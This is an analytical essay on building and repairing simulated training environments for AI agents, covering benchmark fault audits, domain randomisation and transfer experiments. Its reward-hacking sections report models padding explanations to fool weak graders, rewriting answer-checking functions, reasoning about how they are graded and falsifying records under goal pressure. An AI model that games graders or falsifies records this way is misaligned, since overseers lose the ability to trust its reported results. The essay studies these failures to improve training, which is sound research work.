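Scripted checks miss some faults, which later cause rollouts to fail. Pandya and colleagues attribute a failed rollout to a weakness in the model only after ruling out other causes. Software agents check whether the pages allowed the model to reach the goal, whether the records named in the task exist and whether the grader tested the right condition. If the cause remains unclear, the team prefers to repair the simulated world, since leaving out one task does less harm than teaching the model the wrong lesson. Repairs may change the application, the task's wording or the grader, but they must not reduce what the task requires.

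This rule becomes more important as the agent improves. Suppose that 10 of 100 tasks are impossible and the agent solves 80 per cent of the other 90. It fails 28 tasks, of which 10, or 36 per cent, are impossible. Once it solves 95 per cent of the other 90, impossible tasks make up 69 per cent of its failures.

In EchoStay, the lodging marketplace, agents couldn't reliably operate the control for the number of guests. They left it at its default value, and the bookings failed. A human tester might never notice, because people set the number without thinking about it. The repair raised the share of these bookings that agents could complete from 48 to 78 per cent. Other worlds had different faults:

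- EchoForum needed changes to its pages and faster loading. In one set of 37 tasks, the number solved went from 0 to 36.
- EchoChat's grader no longer matched the data. Correcting it raised the share of tasks that the team could grade from 34 to 99 per cent.
- EchoForge's server could perform an action for which the pages had no button.

After two rounds of repairs to EchoStay, the model trained on GPT-5.4's successful attempts at its tasks scored 38.5 per cent, up from 16.2 per cent. GPT-5.4 itself scored 50.4 per cent. The training was supervised fine-tuning, so the result doesn't measure how the repairs would affect reinforcement learning.

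The team also measured each round in its own version of EchoStay, so some of the gain may come from repairs to the test. On the bookings affected by the guest control, an agent that completed half of the possible bookings in each version would have gone from 24 to 39 per cent without learning anything. Pandya and colleagues argue that they can't isolate the effect of a single repair, because the repaired application makes new tasks possible. Running the first model in the repaired version would still have shown how much of the gain came from the test itself, but they don't report that comparison.

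### How often careful work is faulty

Three benchmarks that experts had vetted turned out to contain many errors:

| Benchmark | Tasks under review | Faulty tasks |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | The full set of 350 | 147 (42%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500, chosen because a model often failed them | About 82 (59.4% of the 138) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731, with closer review of 286 | 200 (27.4%) or 249 (34.1%), depending on the reviewers |

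Expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI had a random sample reviewed a second time and found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a new AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, so a second check by a similar expert had evidently missed most of them. The corrected edition followed in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones.

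To clean up SWE-bench, OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. For the 2026 audit, it selected 138 of these that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each. The 59.4 per cent fault rate therefore applies only to tasks that were already suspect. Even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, about 16 per cent of the full benchmark would be faulty.

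OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026 after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that software agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, and that a separate group of engineers found 249. A user comment on the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* provides weak evidence from outside OpenAI. The commenter claims to have audited the full set independently and says 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks are unsolvable.

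Tests that check too little are the most worrying fault for training because they reward unfinished work. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks, while the software agents considered it the main problem in 4.1 per cent. An audit that starts from failures, as the one of SWE-bench Verified did, will find few such tasks because models pass them, so builders also need to examine easy successes.

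These figures come from benchmarks, so they are only a rough guide to how common faults are in private training worlds. The private rate could be higher or lower, since public benchmarks attract critics and a laboratory can inspect thousands of rollouts in its own worlds. The closest public figure for training tasks comes from the applications Wang and colleagues generated, where the reviewing models judged more than a tenth of the tasks impossible.

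### A score without the reasons behind it

A shop wants refund tickets closed because a closed ticket normally means that the customer has her money. An employee who closes a ticket without paying will hear from the customer again. A thin simulated environment may include the ticket and the score but no returning customer, accounts or finance department. Nothing that happens later depends on whether the agent paid, and skipping the payment saves a step. An environment that includes the score but leaves out the reasons for the task therefore encourages reward hacking.

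Restoring the reasons behind a task isn't enough, because training responds only to reward. If a simulated customer complains after grading has ended, the complaint has no effect on training. Including it in the grade is useful because an agent can't prevent the complaint just by changing the ticket's status. A simulated user who accepts an honest report of failure removes another motive for cheating.

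In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), researchers trained a model to give explanations that cite the features behind a decision. With an exact grader, its average score on new cases rose from 0.731 to 0.871 over 150 training steps, though this is the mean of only two runs. With a weaker grader that checked whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, the model learned to pad its explanations, which the grader couldn't detect. In one case it cited eight features when three would have been enough. A grader that rewarded only the outcome gave no learning signal in 137 of the 150 steps, and the true score fell to 0.714. One of the four grader weaknesses they tested did no damage.

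Closer monitoring of the training data would not have solved the problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which studies training against automatic checks, considers a complete record of the tasks, the attempts, the grader's verdicts and every quantity calculated from them. If two different accounts of which attempts were truly correct both fit that record, training would have run the same way under either, so no program that reads only the record can tell which is true. The builder needs outside information, such as an experienced refund clerk's opinion of 20 successful rollouts.

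### Hacking learned from honest answers

Even a correct grader doesn't fully control what an agent learns. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, 2025) describes an experiment with programming problems, some of which had incorrect tests. A hack was code that recognised a test and returned the expected result instead of solving the problem.

Researchers gave GPT-4o-mini a prompt that encouraged hacking, drew ten answers to each problem and selected honest ones. Further filtering left 146 examples. They then removed the encouraging prompt from these examples and fine-tuned several models on them. GPT-4o hacked more often than it had before training, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high rates, hacked less. But every model hacked more often than it did after the standard version of the training, which kept the prompt.

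One possible explanation is the reasoning that accompanied the honest answers. In the discussion of *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, the lead author reports that half of the reasoning texts mentioned a test and 32 per cent stated an intention to pass the tests. The models may have learned to think about the tests and then sometimes acted on those thoughts. The experiment doesn't establish this, because no model was trained on the answers alone. A few hacks missed among the honest answers are an unlikely cause, because the author read many of the examples and removed the two or three hacks she found.

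The experiment used fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning also raises the probability of everything the agent wrote in a successful attempt, including its reasoning. At the refund desk, if an agent considers skipping the approval, decides against it and earns a reward of 1, it becomes more likely to consider skipping it next time.

The prompt can also help limit hacking after training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested *inoculation prompting*, in which the training instructions mention a loophole in the task. The task was an arithmetic puzzle, and the model could pass by rewriting the function that checked its answer. Two small Qwen models that were told about this loophole used it nearly 100 per cent of the time in training, but almost stopped using it when they were tested without the instruction.

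Both results are consistent with models learning to associate a behaviour with the prompt that accompanies it. In *Countdown-Code*, the prompt permitting the hack was present during training, so the hacking largely stopped when the prompt was later removed. In the 2025 experiment, the encouraging prompt was absent during training, so the behaviour it had produced became part of how the models ordinarily acted. Azarbal later proposed a remedy based on this idea, in which a model answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and is then trained on those answers with a more permissive prompt.

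The *Countdown-Code* instruction described the exact loophole, and a builder who knows a loophole that precisely should close it. The result is more relevant to loopholes the builder suspects but hasn't found, though an instruction about those would have to be vaguer than the one in the experiment.

### Whether hacking spreads to other conduct

A larger concern is *emergent misalignment*, in which a model that has learned one narrow kind of misconduct also behaves badly in unrelated situations. Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, linked it to reward hacking.

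In March 2026, OpenAI published results from a part of o3's training that came before any safety training. OpenAI looked for a misaligned persona, in which the model takes on the character of a bad actor, and found none. It also ran two sets of tests from Anthropic's study and found no misaligned behaviour or reasoning in either.

OpenAI's result doesn't contradict the link that Anthropic proposed. Successful reward hacking remained very rare throughout the part of training that OpenAI examined, so the model had little hacking experience that could have spread. The result is reassuring about a run with few hacks, but it doesn't show what happens when a faulty grader rewards them often.

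The model still behaved badly in other tests. In a scenario that pushed it strongly towards a goal, it falsified records in 95.2 per cent of samples near the end of this training, compared with 0.7 per cent for the released version. The model in training also reasoned more and more about how its work would be graded, which OpenAI calls metagaming. A builder who measured only reward hacking in this run would have missed the falsified records.

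## Varying what cannot be copied exactly

Even a simulated refund desk that passes every check copies one shop at one moment. The shop may raise its refund limit next month or redesign its order page, and an agent sold to many shops will have to follow handbooks its builder has never read. When a builder can't know a detail, or can't count on it staying the same, they can train the agent on many versions of the environment that vary that detail. If the range is wide enough, the real setting will be just another version to the agent.

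### Domain randomisation

Roboticists call this *domain randomisation*. In the notation of Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, a list of numbers λ describes one version of the simulator, such as the friction of the fingertips, the size of a block and the delay before a motor responds. The environment with those settings is e_λ, and training draws λ from a distribution P_φ. If J(π, e_λ) is the expected total reward of policy π in that version, training looks for the policy with the highest average:

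maximise over π: E_{λ ~ P_φ} [ J(π, e_λ) ]

In the simplest case, the program draws each setting uniformly between a lower and an upper bound, and φ is the list of those bounds. At the refund desk, λ could contain the approval limit, the supervisor's delay and the layout of the order page.

If a varied fact changes the right action, the agent has to be able to find it out, just as it has to be able to see an order's price. For example, if the limit changes from version to version, it has to be in the handbook.

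*Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces the idea back to at least 1997, when Jakobi proposed completely randomising every aspect of a simulator that has no basis in reality and slightly randomising the aspects that do. Complete randomisation removes accidental clues. For example, if a builder's program happens to give all large orders ticket numbers above 5,000, the agent can learn to ask for approval whenever it sees a high number. Assigning ticket numbers at random prevents this.

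### From coloured blocks to a robot hand

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, tested the idea on a network that locates an object on a table from a single camera image. Each simulated scene had random colours, gradients or checks on every surface, random lights, a slightly displaced camera and up to ten distractor objects. The researchers did not try to make the images realistic.

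The network's average error was about 1.5 centimetres on 480 real webcam photographs, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres on simulated images. Accuracy fell considerably when training used fewer than 1,000 textures. A robot that relied on two of these detectors picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. The network learned from labelled images rather than by reinforcement, but researchers soon applied the same reasoning to policies.

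Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand in simulation to turn a block to a requested orientation and to solve a Rubik's cube. A standard program worked out the moves for the cube, so the hand had to learn only how to carry them out. Training started with a single version of the simulation, calibrated to the real robot, and an automatic procedure then widened the ranges of its settings. The procedure fixes one setting at an end of its range and measures the agent's average performance there. It moves that end outwards if the average is above an upper threshold and inwards if it is below a lower one.

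With the block, the researchers counted how many requested orientations the hand reached in a row, up to a maximum of 50:

| How the ranges were set | Training time | Average in simulation | Average on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatically, early in training | 0.6 days | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatically, later | 4.4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatically, later still | 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
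| Automatically, longest and largest run | – | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The two runs of 13.8 days are the fairest comparison, because they differed only in the versions they trained on. The run with hand-set ranges scored better than the other in simulation, but only about a fifth as high on the robot. Akkaya and colleagues had tuned those ranges for an earlier state of the equipment and didn't adjust them after changing it, so the real hand probably no longer fell within them. The robot scores are rough, because each comes from ten trials. The largest run also used more computing, so variety may not explain all of its advantage.

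Accuracy still mattered even with variation. The same project found that modelling the finger joints more closely improved performance significantly, and it centred its ranges of variation on the calibrated model.

Later work automated the choice of versions further. Pandya and colleagues describe methods that search for useful variations inside a fixed, correct simulator. They argue that generated software needs more than this because its program, tasks and grader all start out faulty. For language-model agents, Li and colleagues use the term *scaling-driven evolution* for widening the range of environments, with either more varied scenarios or entirely new structures.

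### How many versions an agent can memorise

With too few versions, an agent can memorize each one. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) measured this in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* using Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with program-generated levels. They trained agents on 100 to 100,000 levels of each game and tested them on the full range of levels.

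With small training sets, the agents did much better on levels they had seen than on new ones in almost every game. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, once the set was large enough, adding levels also improved the score on the training levels. Cobbe and colleagues think the easier levels in a large set help the agent with the harder ones.

They also trained agents on levels that always came in the same order, with each attempt starting at the first level and ending at the first failure. In most games the agents learned to get through several levels and appeared to be making progress. But when the order became random, they turned out to have learned almost nothing about the game. The same could happen to agents trained in a world that always opens with the same inbox and the same ten tickets.

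*Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) still reports significant gaps between performance on training and test levels in all 16 games, even with leading algorithms. However, the figure of 10,000 doesn't apply to office agents. Procgen agents are small networks trained from scratch on pixels alone, whereas a language model has already learned what a refund is. It may therefore need fewer versions to learn the general rule, though it can also memorise far more of them.

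### The best policy in training can be a poor one elsewhere

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) shows that the policy that does best on the training versions of an environment may not be the best choice for new versions, even when both come from the same source. Memorising the training versions can therefore hurt performance on new ones.

In their example, a robot feeds the otters in a zoo. It can find them by looking through the windows of all the enclosures, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo, or by reading a hand-drawn map. The robot can learn every map in the training zoos perfectly, so reading the map always works there and training favours it. In a new zoo, it may misread the map. Unless it reads more than 95 per cent of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows, although this was the worse method in every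 training zoo.

Ghosh and colleagues express this as uncertainty about which environment the agent is in. Let D be everything the training versions reveal and P(M | D) the probability, given D, that M is the true environment. If the initial assumptions about possible environments are right, the expected result in use is

E_{M ~ P(M | D)} [ J(π, M) ]

Ordinary training instead finds the policy that is best in one environment consistent with D and ignores the others. The paper proves that such a policy can be arbitrarily worse than the one that maximises the average above. The better policy often has to depend on what happens during the attempt, because those events show which environment it is in.

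A refund agent can fail in the same way. Suppose it trains in 20 simulated shops, each with its own refund limit. Looking up the limit in the handbook works for 95 per cent of tickets, because the extra steps sometimes use up the agent's turns. Remembering that the shop called Lumen has a limit of 80 euros works every time. Training therefore rewards remembering, but in a new shop the agent has no limit to remember, so it guesses. The builder could add thousands of shops, but it takes less work to draw a new limit for every task, as in the repaired refund desk, so that the shop's name no longer predicts the limit.

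Memorising also removes the practice an agent needs in recovering from mistakes. In one of the paper's experiments, an agent had to name the item of clothing in a picture and could keep guessing until it was right. On the training pictures, its first guess was always correct. On new pictures, it often guessed wrong and then repeated the same wrong answer until the attempt ended. A version that ruled out its failed guesses did just as well on the training pictures and better on new ones.

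As a remedy, Ghosh and colleagues propose training several policies on overlapping samples of the levels and penalising them for disagreeing. On four Procgen games with 200 training levels, this method beat a standard algorithm on new levels in three games and matched it in the fourth. In a maze game with only 50 training levels, the standard algorithm got steadily worse on new mazes and ended up performing worse than the untrained agent it started from.

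### One control in a hundred forms

Pandya and colleagues built two worlds, each covering variations of a single skill. Their agents could search a booking site and open the right listing but sometimes failed to enter a date on an unfamiliar calendar. Another booking site would have added only one more calendar, so they generated 100 small pages around six kinds of date picker, in settings from ten fields, and 200 pages around 20 kinds of search filter. They kept back ten kinds of date picker for testing, including scroll wheels and fiscal-quarter selectors, along with nine kinds of combined filter panel.

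They trained a model with 9 billion parameters to imitate GPT-5.4's successful attempts on these pages, and measured how many tasks it completed with the controls it had never seen:

| Training | New date pickers | New filter panels |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the basic action format | 34.0% | 62.8% |
| Date pickers only | 54.0% | 82.1% |
| Filters only | 50.7% | 84.1% |
| Both | 57.3% | 84.8% |

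With both worlds, the model also rose from 29.5 to 34.3 per cent on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on real public websites.

Pandya and colleagues conclude that the model learned a rule rather than a layout, and the scores support them. The model improved by 23.5 points on the kinds of date picker used in training and by 23.3 on new kinds, so the benefit did not depend on having seen the control before. But much of the gain seems to have had little to do with dates, since training on filters alone produced 16.7 of the 23.3 points on new date pickers. The model may mostly have learned general habits, such as checking whether a click worked and submitting the form at the end. GPT-5.4 completed 94.7 per cent of the tasks with new date pickers, and most of the gap between it and the smaller model remained after training.

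The same project compared two ways of spending a larger training budget. In one, the researchers kept the set of worlds fixed and added more of GPT-5.4's successful attempts. The average score on the simulated worlds kept rising, though more slowly. On real websites the benefit ran out:

| Successful attempts used | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| 6,400 | 54.8% | 40.1% |
| About 20,000 | 55.6% | 37.2% |

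When the researchers added new worlds instead, the simulated average kept rising, and so did the score on WebVoyager, another benchmark of tasks on live sites. The WebVoyager score was highest with all twelve worlds. Adding worlds normally adds attempts too, but extra attempts alone had stopped helping, so they are unlikely to explain the gain. Pandya and colleagues infer that each world can teach only a limited amount of transferable skill. Their evidence comes from training one small model by imitation, and reinforcement learning may stop improving at a different point.

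### Tools and harnesses vary too

A *harness* is the software that connects a model to its tools and passes messages between them. Developers can easily forget to vary it because they usually use one for everything.

In *Better Models*, a blog post from July, Ronacher (2026) describes a problem that may come from this. He investigated reports about Pi, a coding harness from outside Anthropic whose editing tool expects a list of changes, each with the old text and the new text. Two recent Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, sometimes added fields that don't exist, with names such as "requireUnique" or "matchCase". The edits were right in the calls he inspected, but Pi rejected them because of the extra fields and prompted the model to try again. None of the older Claude models did this, nor did the OpenAI coding models he tried.

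The error appeared only in some long sessions. When Ronacher continued one user's session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20 per cent of the time, but a simple request to edit a file never triggered the error. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved the failure rate. A strict mode, which appears to prevent the model from writing any field that the tool doesn't define, eliminated the error.

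He suspects that the newer models practised in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, or in something close to it, though Anthropic has not made this training public. Claude Code's editing tool has a simpler format with one optional field, and its code silently discards unknown fields and accepts several incorrect names for valid fields. If training ran in such a harness, a call with an invented field would have earned the same reward as one without it. The model would also have been trained on edits with one more optional field, and in Pi it would invent a name for that field.

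The observation comes from one programmer's tests, and other differences between the model generations could explain it. But the mechanism is plausible, because training would reinforce a harmless stray field along with the rest of a successful attempt. If so, this is another case of a simulation being more lenient than the real system.

A builder can guard against it without knowing whether Ronacher is right. The training harness should reject any call that the strictest harness in use would reject. The builder can also vary the names of functions and arguments, whether arguments are nested or flat, and the wording of error messages from task to task. The agent then has to read each tool's description, just as varying limits make it read the handbook. If the agent will only run in one harness, training in exactly that one makes more sense.

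### What no amount of variation adds

Suppose a builder takes the original refund desk, the one without an approval rule, and generates 1,000 versions of it. The shops have different names, page layouts and staff. Orders cost anything from 5 to 5,000 euros, and the tickets now show the price. In every version, the agent earns a reward of 1 for paying the refund immediately.

The agent will learn to do this perfectly. It will score 100 per cent on another 200 shops from the same generator, which looks like excellent generalisation, but it will still make the same unauthorised payments in the real shop. The variation may even have made the habit harder to change, because the agent has paid out every amount up to 5,000 euros and never had a reason to look at the price.

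In the formal terms above, λ has no entry for approval, so no range of λ can include the shop. Similarly, in Tobin and colleagues' experiments, training with thousands of random textures did not teach the network to ignore a second object. When they left distractor objects out of training but kept everything else random, the average error on photographs of a single object hardly changed, from 1.3 to 1.5 centimetres, but on photographs with distractors it rose from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres.

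The builder therefore has to add the rule before varying it. The rule also has to apply often enough to affect training, which maximises average reward. If one shop in 100 requires approval and one ticket in ten there is above the limit, an agent that never asks still succeeds on 99.9 per cent of tickets. A smaller number of versions without the rule is still useful, because the agent learns from them to ask only when the handbook requires it.

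### More versions or more depth

Comparing three success rates helps a builder decide which is missing. They are the agent's success on the versions it trained in, on new versions from the same generator, and on a sample of real cases. The figures here are invented:

| Training versions | New versions | Real cases | Likely problem | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 38% | 35% | The tasks are too hard, or broken | Check the tasks and the grader |
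| 95% | 60% | 58% | The agent has memorised its versions | Add versions |
| 95% | 93% | 60% | The real setting differs from every version | Read the failed real cases |

The result in the last row has two possible causes. If the real shop's limit is 800 euros and training never went above 500, widening the range of limits may be enough. If the failures involve a supervisor, a refusal or a record that no version contains, the simulated world needs more depth, because more versions would repeat the omission.

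When depth and variety are both missing, depth should usually come first. A generator reproduces any flaws in its starting point, so a missing rule that could be fixed once before copying may need hundreds of fixes afterwards. Pandya and colleagues similarly argue, from their comparison of deep and shallow worlds, that new environments add variety only once each supports its workflows properly, and that until then they add noise.

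Once a generator exists, producing another version takes little more than computing time, whereas adding depth requires somebody who knows the job. The expert's time is best used on the rules and consequences that determine how real cases turn out, and a program can vary the rest. When an agent fails because of one awkward control, such as the calendars on the booking sites, it needs only many forms of that control, without an expert or another full application.

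## Measuring whether training carries over to real use

Comparing an agent's scores on training, new and real cases shows where it falls short, but not whether a richer world would have trained a better agent. Testing that requires training copies of one model in a richer and a poorer world, then comparing how well they do real work. Li and colleagues take the common view that agents trained in simplified environments may struggle with more complex real tasks. The few experiments that bear on this view support it less than its popularity would suggest.

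### A fair comparison

Suppose the owner of the refund desk wants to know whether the approval rule and the simulated supervisor are worth including. The builder makes a copy of the finished world without the rule, the supervisor or the approval records, and leaves the tickets, customers and page layouts unchanged. One copy of the starting model trains in each world, and a third gets no training. The untrained copy is needed to tell whether a world improves the model or only harms it less than the other world does.

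It is hard to give both worlds the same training budget, because attempts can differ greatly in length. In Echoverse, a successful attempt averages 33.8 actions on a lodging task and 4.7 on a filter task, so the same number of successful attempts gives the agent about seven times as many actions to learn from on lodging tasks. In reinforcement learning, a thin world can also waste attempts on tasks that the agent already solves every time. The builder can run the comparison twice, once with equal numbers of attempts and once with equal computing. If training in the richer world works better both times, the budget doesn't explain the difference.

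All three agents then work on real tickets that none of them has seen, with the same harness and the same grader. They can propose actions for a clerk to carry out or reject, so they don't have to move any money themselves. Only one ticket in ten is for an order above the limit, so a random sample of 100 would contain only about ten relevant tickets. It's better to draw half the test from large orders and report unauthorised payments separately.

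The number of test tasks determines how small a difference the experiment can detect. If an agent's true success rate is p and it attempts n tasks once each, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For success rates near 50 per cent, this gives:

| Test tasks | Standard error of one score | Difference needed to stand out from chance |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 8.2 points | 23 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 14 points |
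| 400 | 2.5 points | 7 points |
| 1,600 | 1.3 points | 3.5 points |

The last column uses the usual 95 per cent threshold and treats the two scores as independent. Giving both agents the same tasks and comparing them task by task is more precise. If both get the same result on 80 per cent of 400 tasks, the margin falls from 7 points to about 4.4. Repeating each task reduces the effect of chance in single attempts, but not in the builder's choice of tasks. Training is also partly random, so at least two or three copies of the agent should be trained in each world.

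### Deep and shallow worlds on two live sites

Pandya and colleagues ran a comparison close to this design on two live websites, the recipe site Allrecipes and Hugging Face, where developers share machine-learning models. For each site they built a shallow world with short, self-contained tasks and a deep one in which early actions changed what the agent could do later. They trained one copy of a 9-billion-parameter model on attempts from the shallow worlds and another on attempts from the deep worlds. Both then attempted tasks on the live sites, taken from the WebVoyager benchmark:

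| Live site | Starting model | After shallow worlds | After deep worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 80.0% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| Hugging Face | 48.0% | 48.0% | 65.0% |

The Hugging Face test had 37 tasks, so each score has a standard error of about 8 points. The 17-point gap between the deep and shallow worlds has a standard error of about 11 points, which gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly −5 to +39. The result favours the deep world, but chance could produce a gap of this size.

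Pandya and colleagues give only the totals, but results for individual tasks would narrow the range. The 17-point gap amounts to about six tasks. If the deep-trained model solved six tasks that the other model failed, and failed none that the other solved, chance would produce such a one-sided result about 3 per cent of the time. If it solved nine that the other failed, and failed three that the other solved, the figure would be about 15 per cent.

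The differences on Allrecipes are smaller. The shallow-trained model scored 75 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for the starting model. Pandya and colleagues say the test had a few dozen tasks, and if it had 40, a 5-point difference would be two tasks. This drop is the only sign in the comparison that training in a shallow world does harm, because the shallow-trained model did as well as the starting model on Hugging Face.

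Both models learned by imitating successful attempts, so the experiment doesn't show how well reinforcement learning would have worked in the same worlds. The deep applications also had longer tasks. Testing a shallow application with long tasks, or a deep one with short tasks, might have shown whether depth or task length made the difference. The two training sets were of comparable size but not matched attempt for attempt, and if "size" means the number of attempts, the deep set contained more actions because its tasks were longer.

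The deep-trained model got stuck in loops less often. The number of Hugging Face tasks that ran out of steps fell from 15 to 9, and this drop of six is close to the number of extra tasks the model solved. Much of the gain may therefore have come from a general habit of not repeating actions that don't work.

Pandya and colleagues read the comparison as evidence that training in a shallow world can be worse than no training, "not as an estimate of how much depth is worth". They report the same scores in their abstract without this caveat.

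### Large gains in simulation, smaller ones outside

The project's main model trained on 21,009 successful attempts from all twelve Echoverse worlds. On the project's own simulated tests, its average score rose from 36.5 to 67.1 per cent. On live websites it improved much less:

| Benchmark | Connection | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Hosted browser | 66.5% | 71.5% |
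| WebVoyager | Ordinary data centre | 50.9% | 55.6% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Hosted browser | 40.5% | 43.4% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Ordinary data centre | 29.5% | 37.2% |

Training raised scores by 31 points in simulation but by only 3 to 8 points on live sites. Pandya and colleagues attribute the difference to coverage, since the live benchmarks mostly test whether agents can find public information, while most of their simulated worlds involve logging in and changing records. That is plausible, but the results would be the same if much of the skill hadn't carried over. Separating the two explanations would require tests on real accounts, such as ones a company sets up for the purpose.

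The browser's connection to websites also affected scores more than training did. A hosted browser service, which avoids the blocks that many sites place on automated visitors, raised the untrained model's WebVoyager score by 15.6 points. Live scores from different projects can therefore differ even when the agents are equally capable.

In a smaller experiment, the team added EchoForge, its code-hosting application, to an existing training mix. The score on GitHub, a live code-hosting site, rose from 58.5 to 63.4 per cent. Adding one application to an otherwise fixed mix is a good design, but both percentages are consistent with a test of 41 tasks, which would make the gain two tasks.

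The project's reinforcement learning run started from the main trained model and used 353 tasks from five of the worlds. The reported result came after 50 updates of 128 attempts each, or 6,400 attempts. The score on 125 held-out tasks rose from 58.8 to 68.0 per cent. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so this gain is also about one and a half standard errors.

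The held-out tasks used the same applications the model had trained in. Pandya and colleagues report no live-site score for the model after reinforcement learning, and they didn't train a second model in shallow versions of the five worlds. The run shows that the worlds can support reinforcement learning, but not whether the result carries over to real software or depends on the worlds' depth.

### Corecraft and the missing control

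Corecraft, Surge AI's customer-support simulation, produced a larger reinforcement learning result. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional online seller of computer parts, with 23 functions for searching and changing its records. The simulation includes some of the awkwardness of real company data. For example, one search function returns at most ten orders and gives no warning when it leaves some out. When GPT-5.2 was asked for all of a product's November orders, it received exactly ten, going back only to 18 November, and treated the list as complete.

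They trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 tasks, with 16 attempts at each. Experts had written a list of criteria for every task, and a language model checked the agent's final reply against them. The reward was the share of criteria met, while a pass in the final test required all of them. After one pass through the training tasks, the scores were:

| Test | Before training | After training |
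|---|---|---|
| 150 held-out Corecraft tasks | 25.37% | 36.76% |
| BFCL, simple function calls | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| BFCL, parallel function calls | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| τ²-bench, shop | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The gain on held-out tasks is about twice its standard error, so it's probably real. Some of the gain may reflect better-written replies, because the judge reads the agent's reply and Mehta and colleagues list clearer and more complete answers among the improvements. Better writing is less likely to explain the gain on τ²-bench, where the state of the database affects the score.

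Toolathlon is the most demanding of the transfer tests because it differs most from customer support. Its 108 tasks cover 32 applications and include managing servers and marking coursework. The number of tasks the model solved in all three runs rose from 10 to 19. Its average number of turns per task also rose, from 27.9 to 33.2, which suggests that it had learned to look further before answering. It still did poorly on monitoring tasks (13.3 per cent solved) and tasks in the note-taking application Notion (8.3 per cent), although these groups contained only five and four tasks.

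These results show that training in Corecraft improves performance elsewhere, but not that Corecraft's realism is the cause. Mehta and colleagues didn't train a model in a simpler version, and they leave comparisons with artificial tasks, simplified criteria and less complex records to future work. Practice with tools in any environment might have produced part of the gain. Training in Agent World Model's generated applications also raised scores on BFCL and τ²-bench, even though most of those applications had at least one bug.

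Surge AI sells training environments, so it has an interest in whether training carries over to real use. A workshop abstract in *Corecraft* (Mehta, 2026) attributes the transfer to the design of the tasks, the experts' criteria and the realistic workflows. The full paper says only that these properties are consistent with the transfer, which is more appropriate because the experiment had no control.

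### Learning to search among people who don't exist

The most awkward results for advocates of realism come from a world that makes almost no attempt at it. Kabra, Saravana Selvam and colleagues (2026), in *PhantomEnvironments*, trained search agents on fictional people, using programmed rules alone to create the world. No person or language model wrote any of the articles or questions. The process has four steps:

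1. A program creates 1,000 people in 100 family trees and gives them friends, jobs, hobbies and dates of birth.
2. It writes one short article about each person from a fixed template and puts the articles into a search index.
3. A grammar combines relationships into questions, such as who is the sister of the friend of Alice's parent. Each relationship is one *hop*, and a question can have up to seven.
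4. A logic program works out every correct answer from the family and friendship records.

The agent starts with only the question. Each search returns three articles, and the agent has up to ten turns to find an answer. Its reward is the *F1 score*, which measures how closely the words of its answer match those of the reference answer and penalises both missing and extra words. The reference answers are correct by construction, and producing another thousand questions takes almost no extra resources.

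Kabra and colleagues trained four small models on about 55,000 of these questions. For comparison, they trained the same models on 55,000 questions about real Wikipedia articles from 2018, with the same training method and search software. They trained each model twice on each set.

Training on fictional people improved all four models on all six tests of search. These are the F1 scores, out of 100, for the largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, in one of its two runs:

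| Test | Source of the facts | Untrained | Trained on fictional people | Trained on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Wikipedia, 2018 | 44.2 | 62.2 | 74.1 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Wikipedia, 2018 | 29.1 | 65.0 | 71.0 |
| MuSiQue | Wikipedia, 2018 | 24.5 | 47.1 | 51.6 |
| SynthWorlds, real names | Wikidata, 2025 | 23.6 | 40.3 | 43.2 |
| SynthWorlds, invented names | The same facts, renamed | 15.6 | 41.8 | 33.8 |
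| FRAMES | Wikipedia, 2023 | 16.2 | 34.9 | 30.7 |

The agents scored as well in a new world with 1,000 different people as in the one they had trained in, and only slightly worse in a world of 10,000 people, so they hadn't just memorised the people in their training world. The two Qwen models also learned to search more when a question had more hops.

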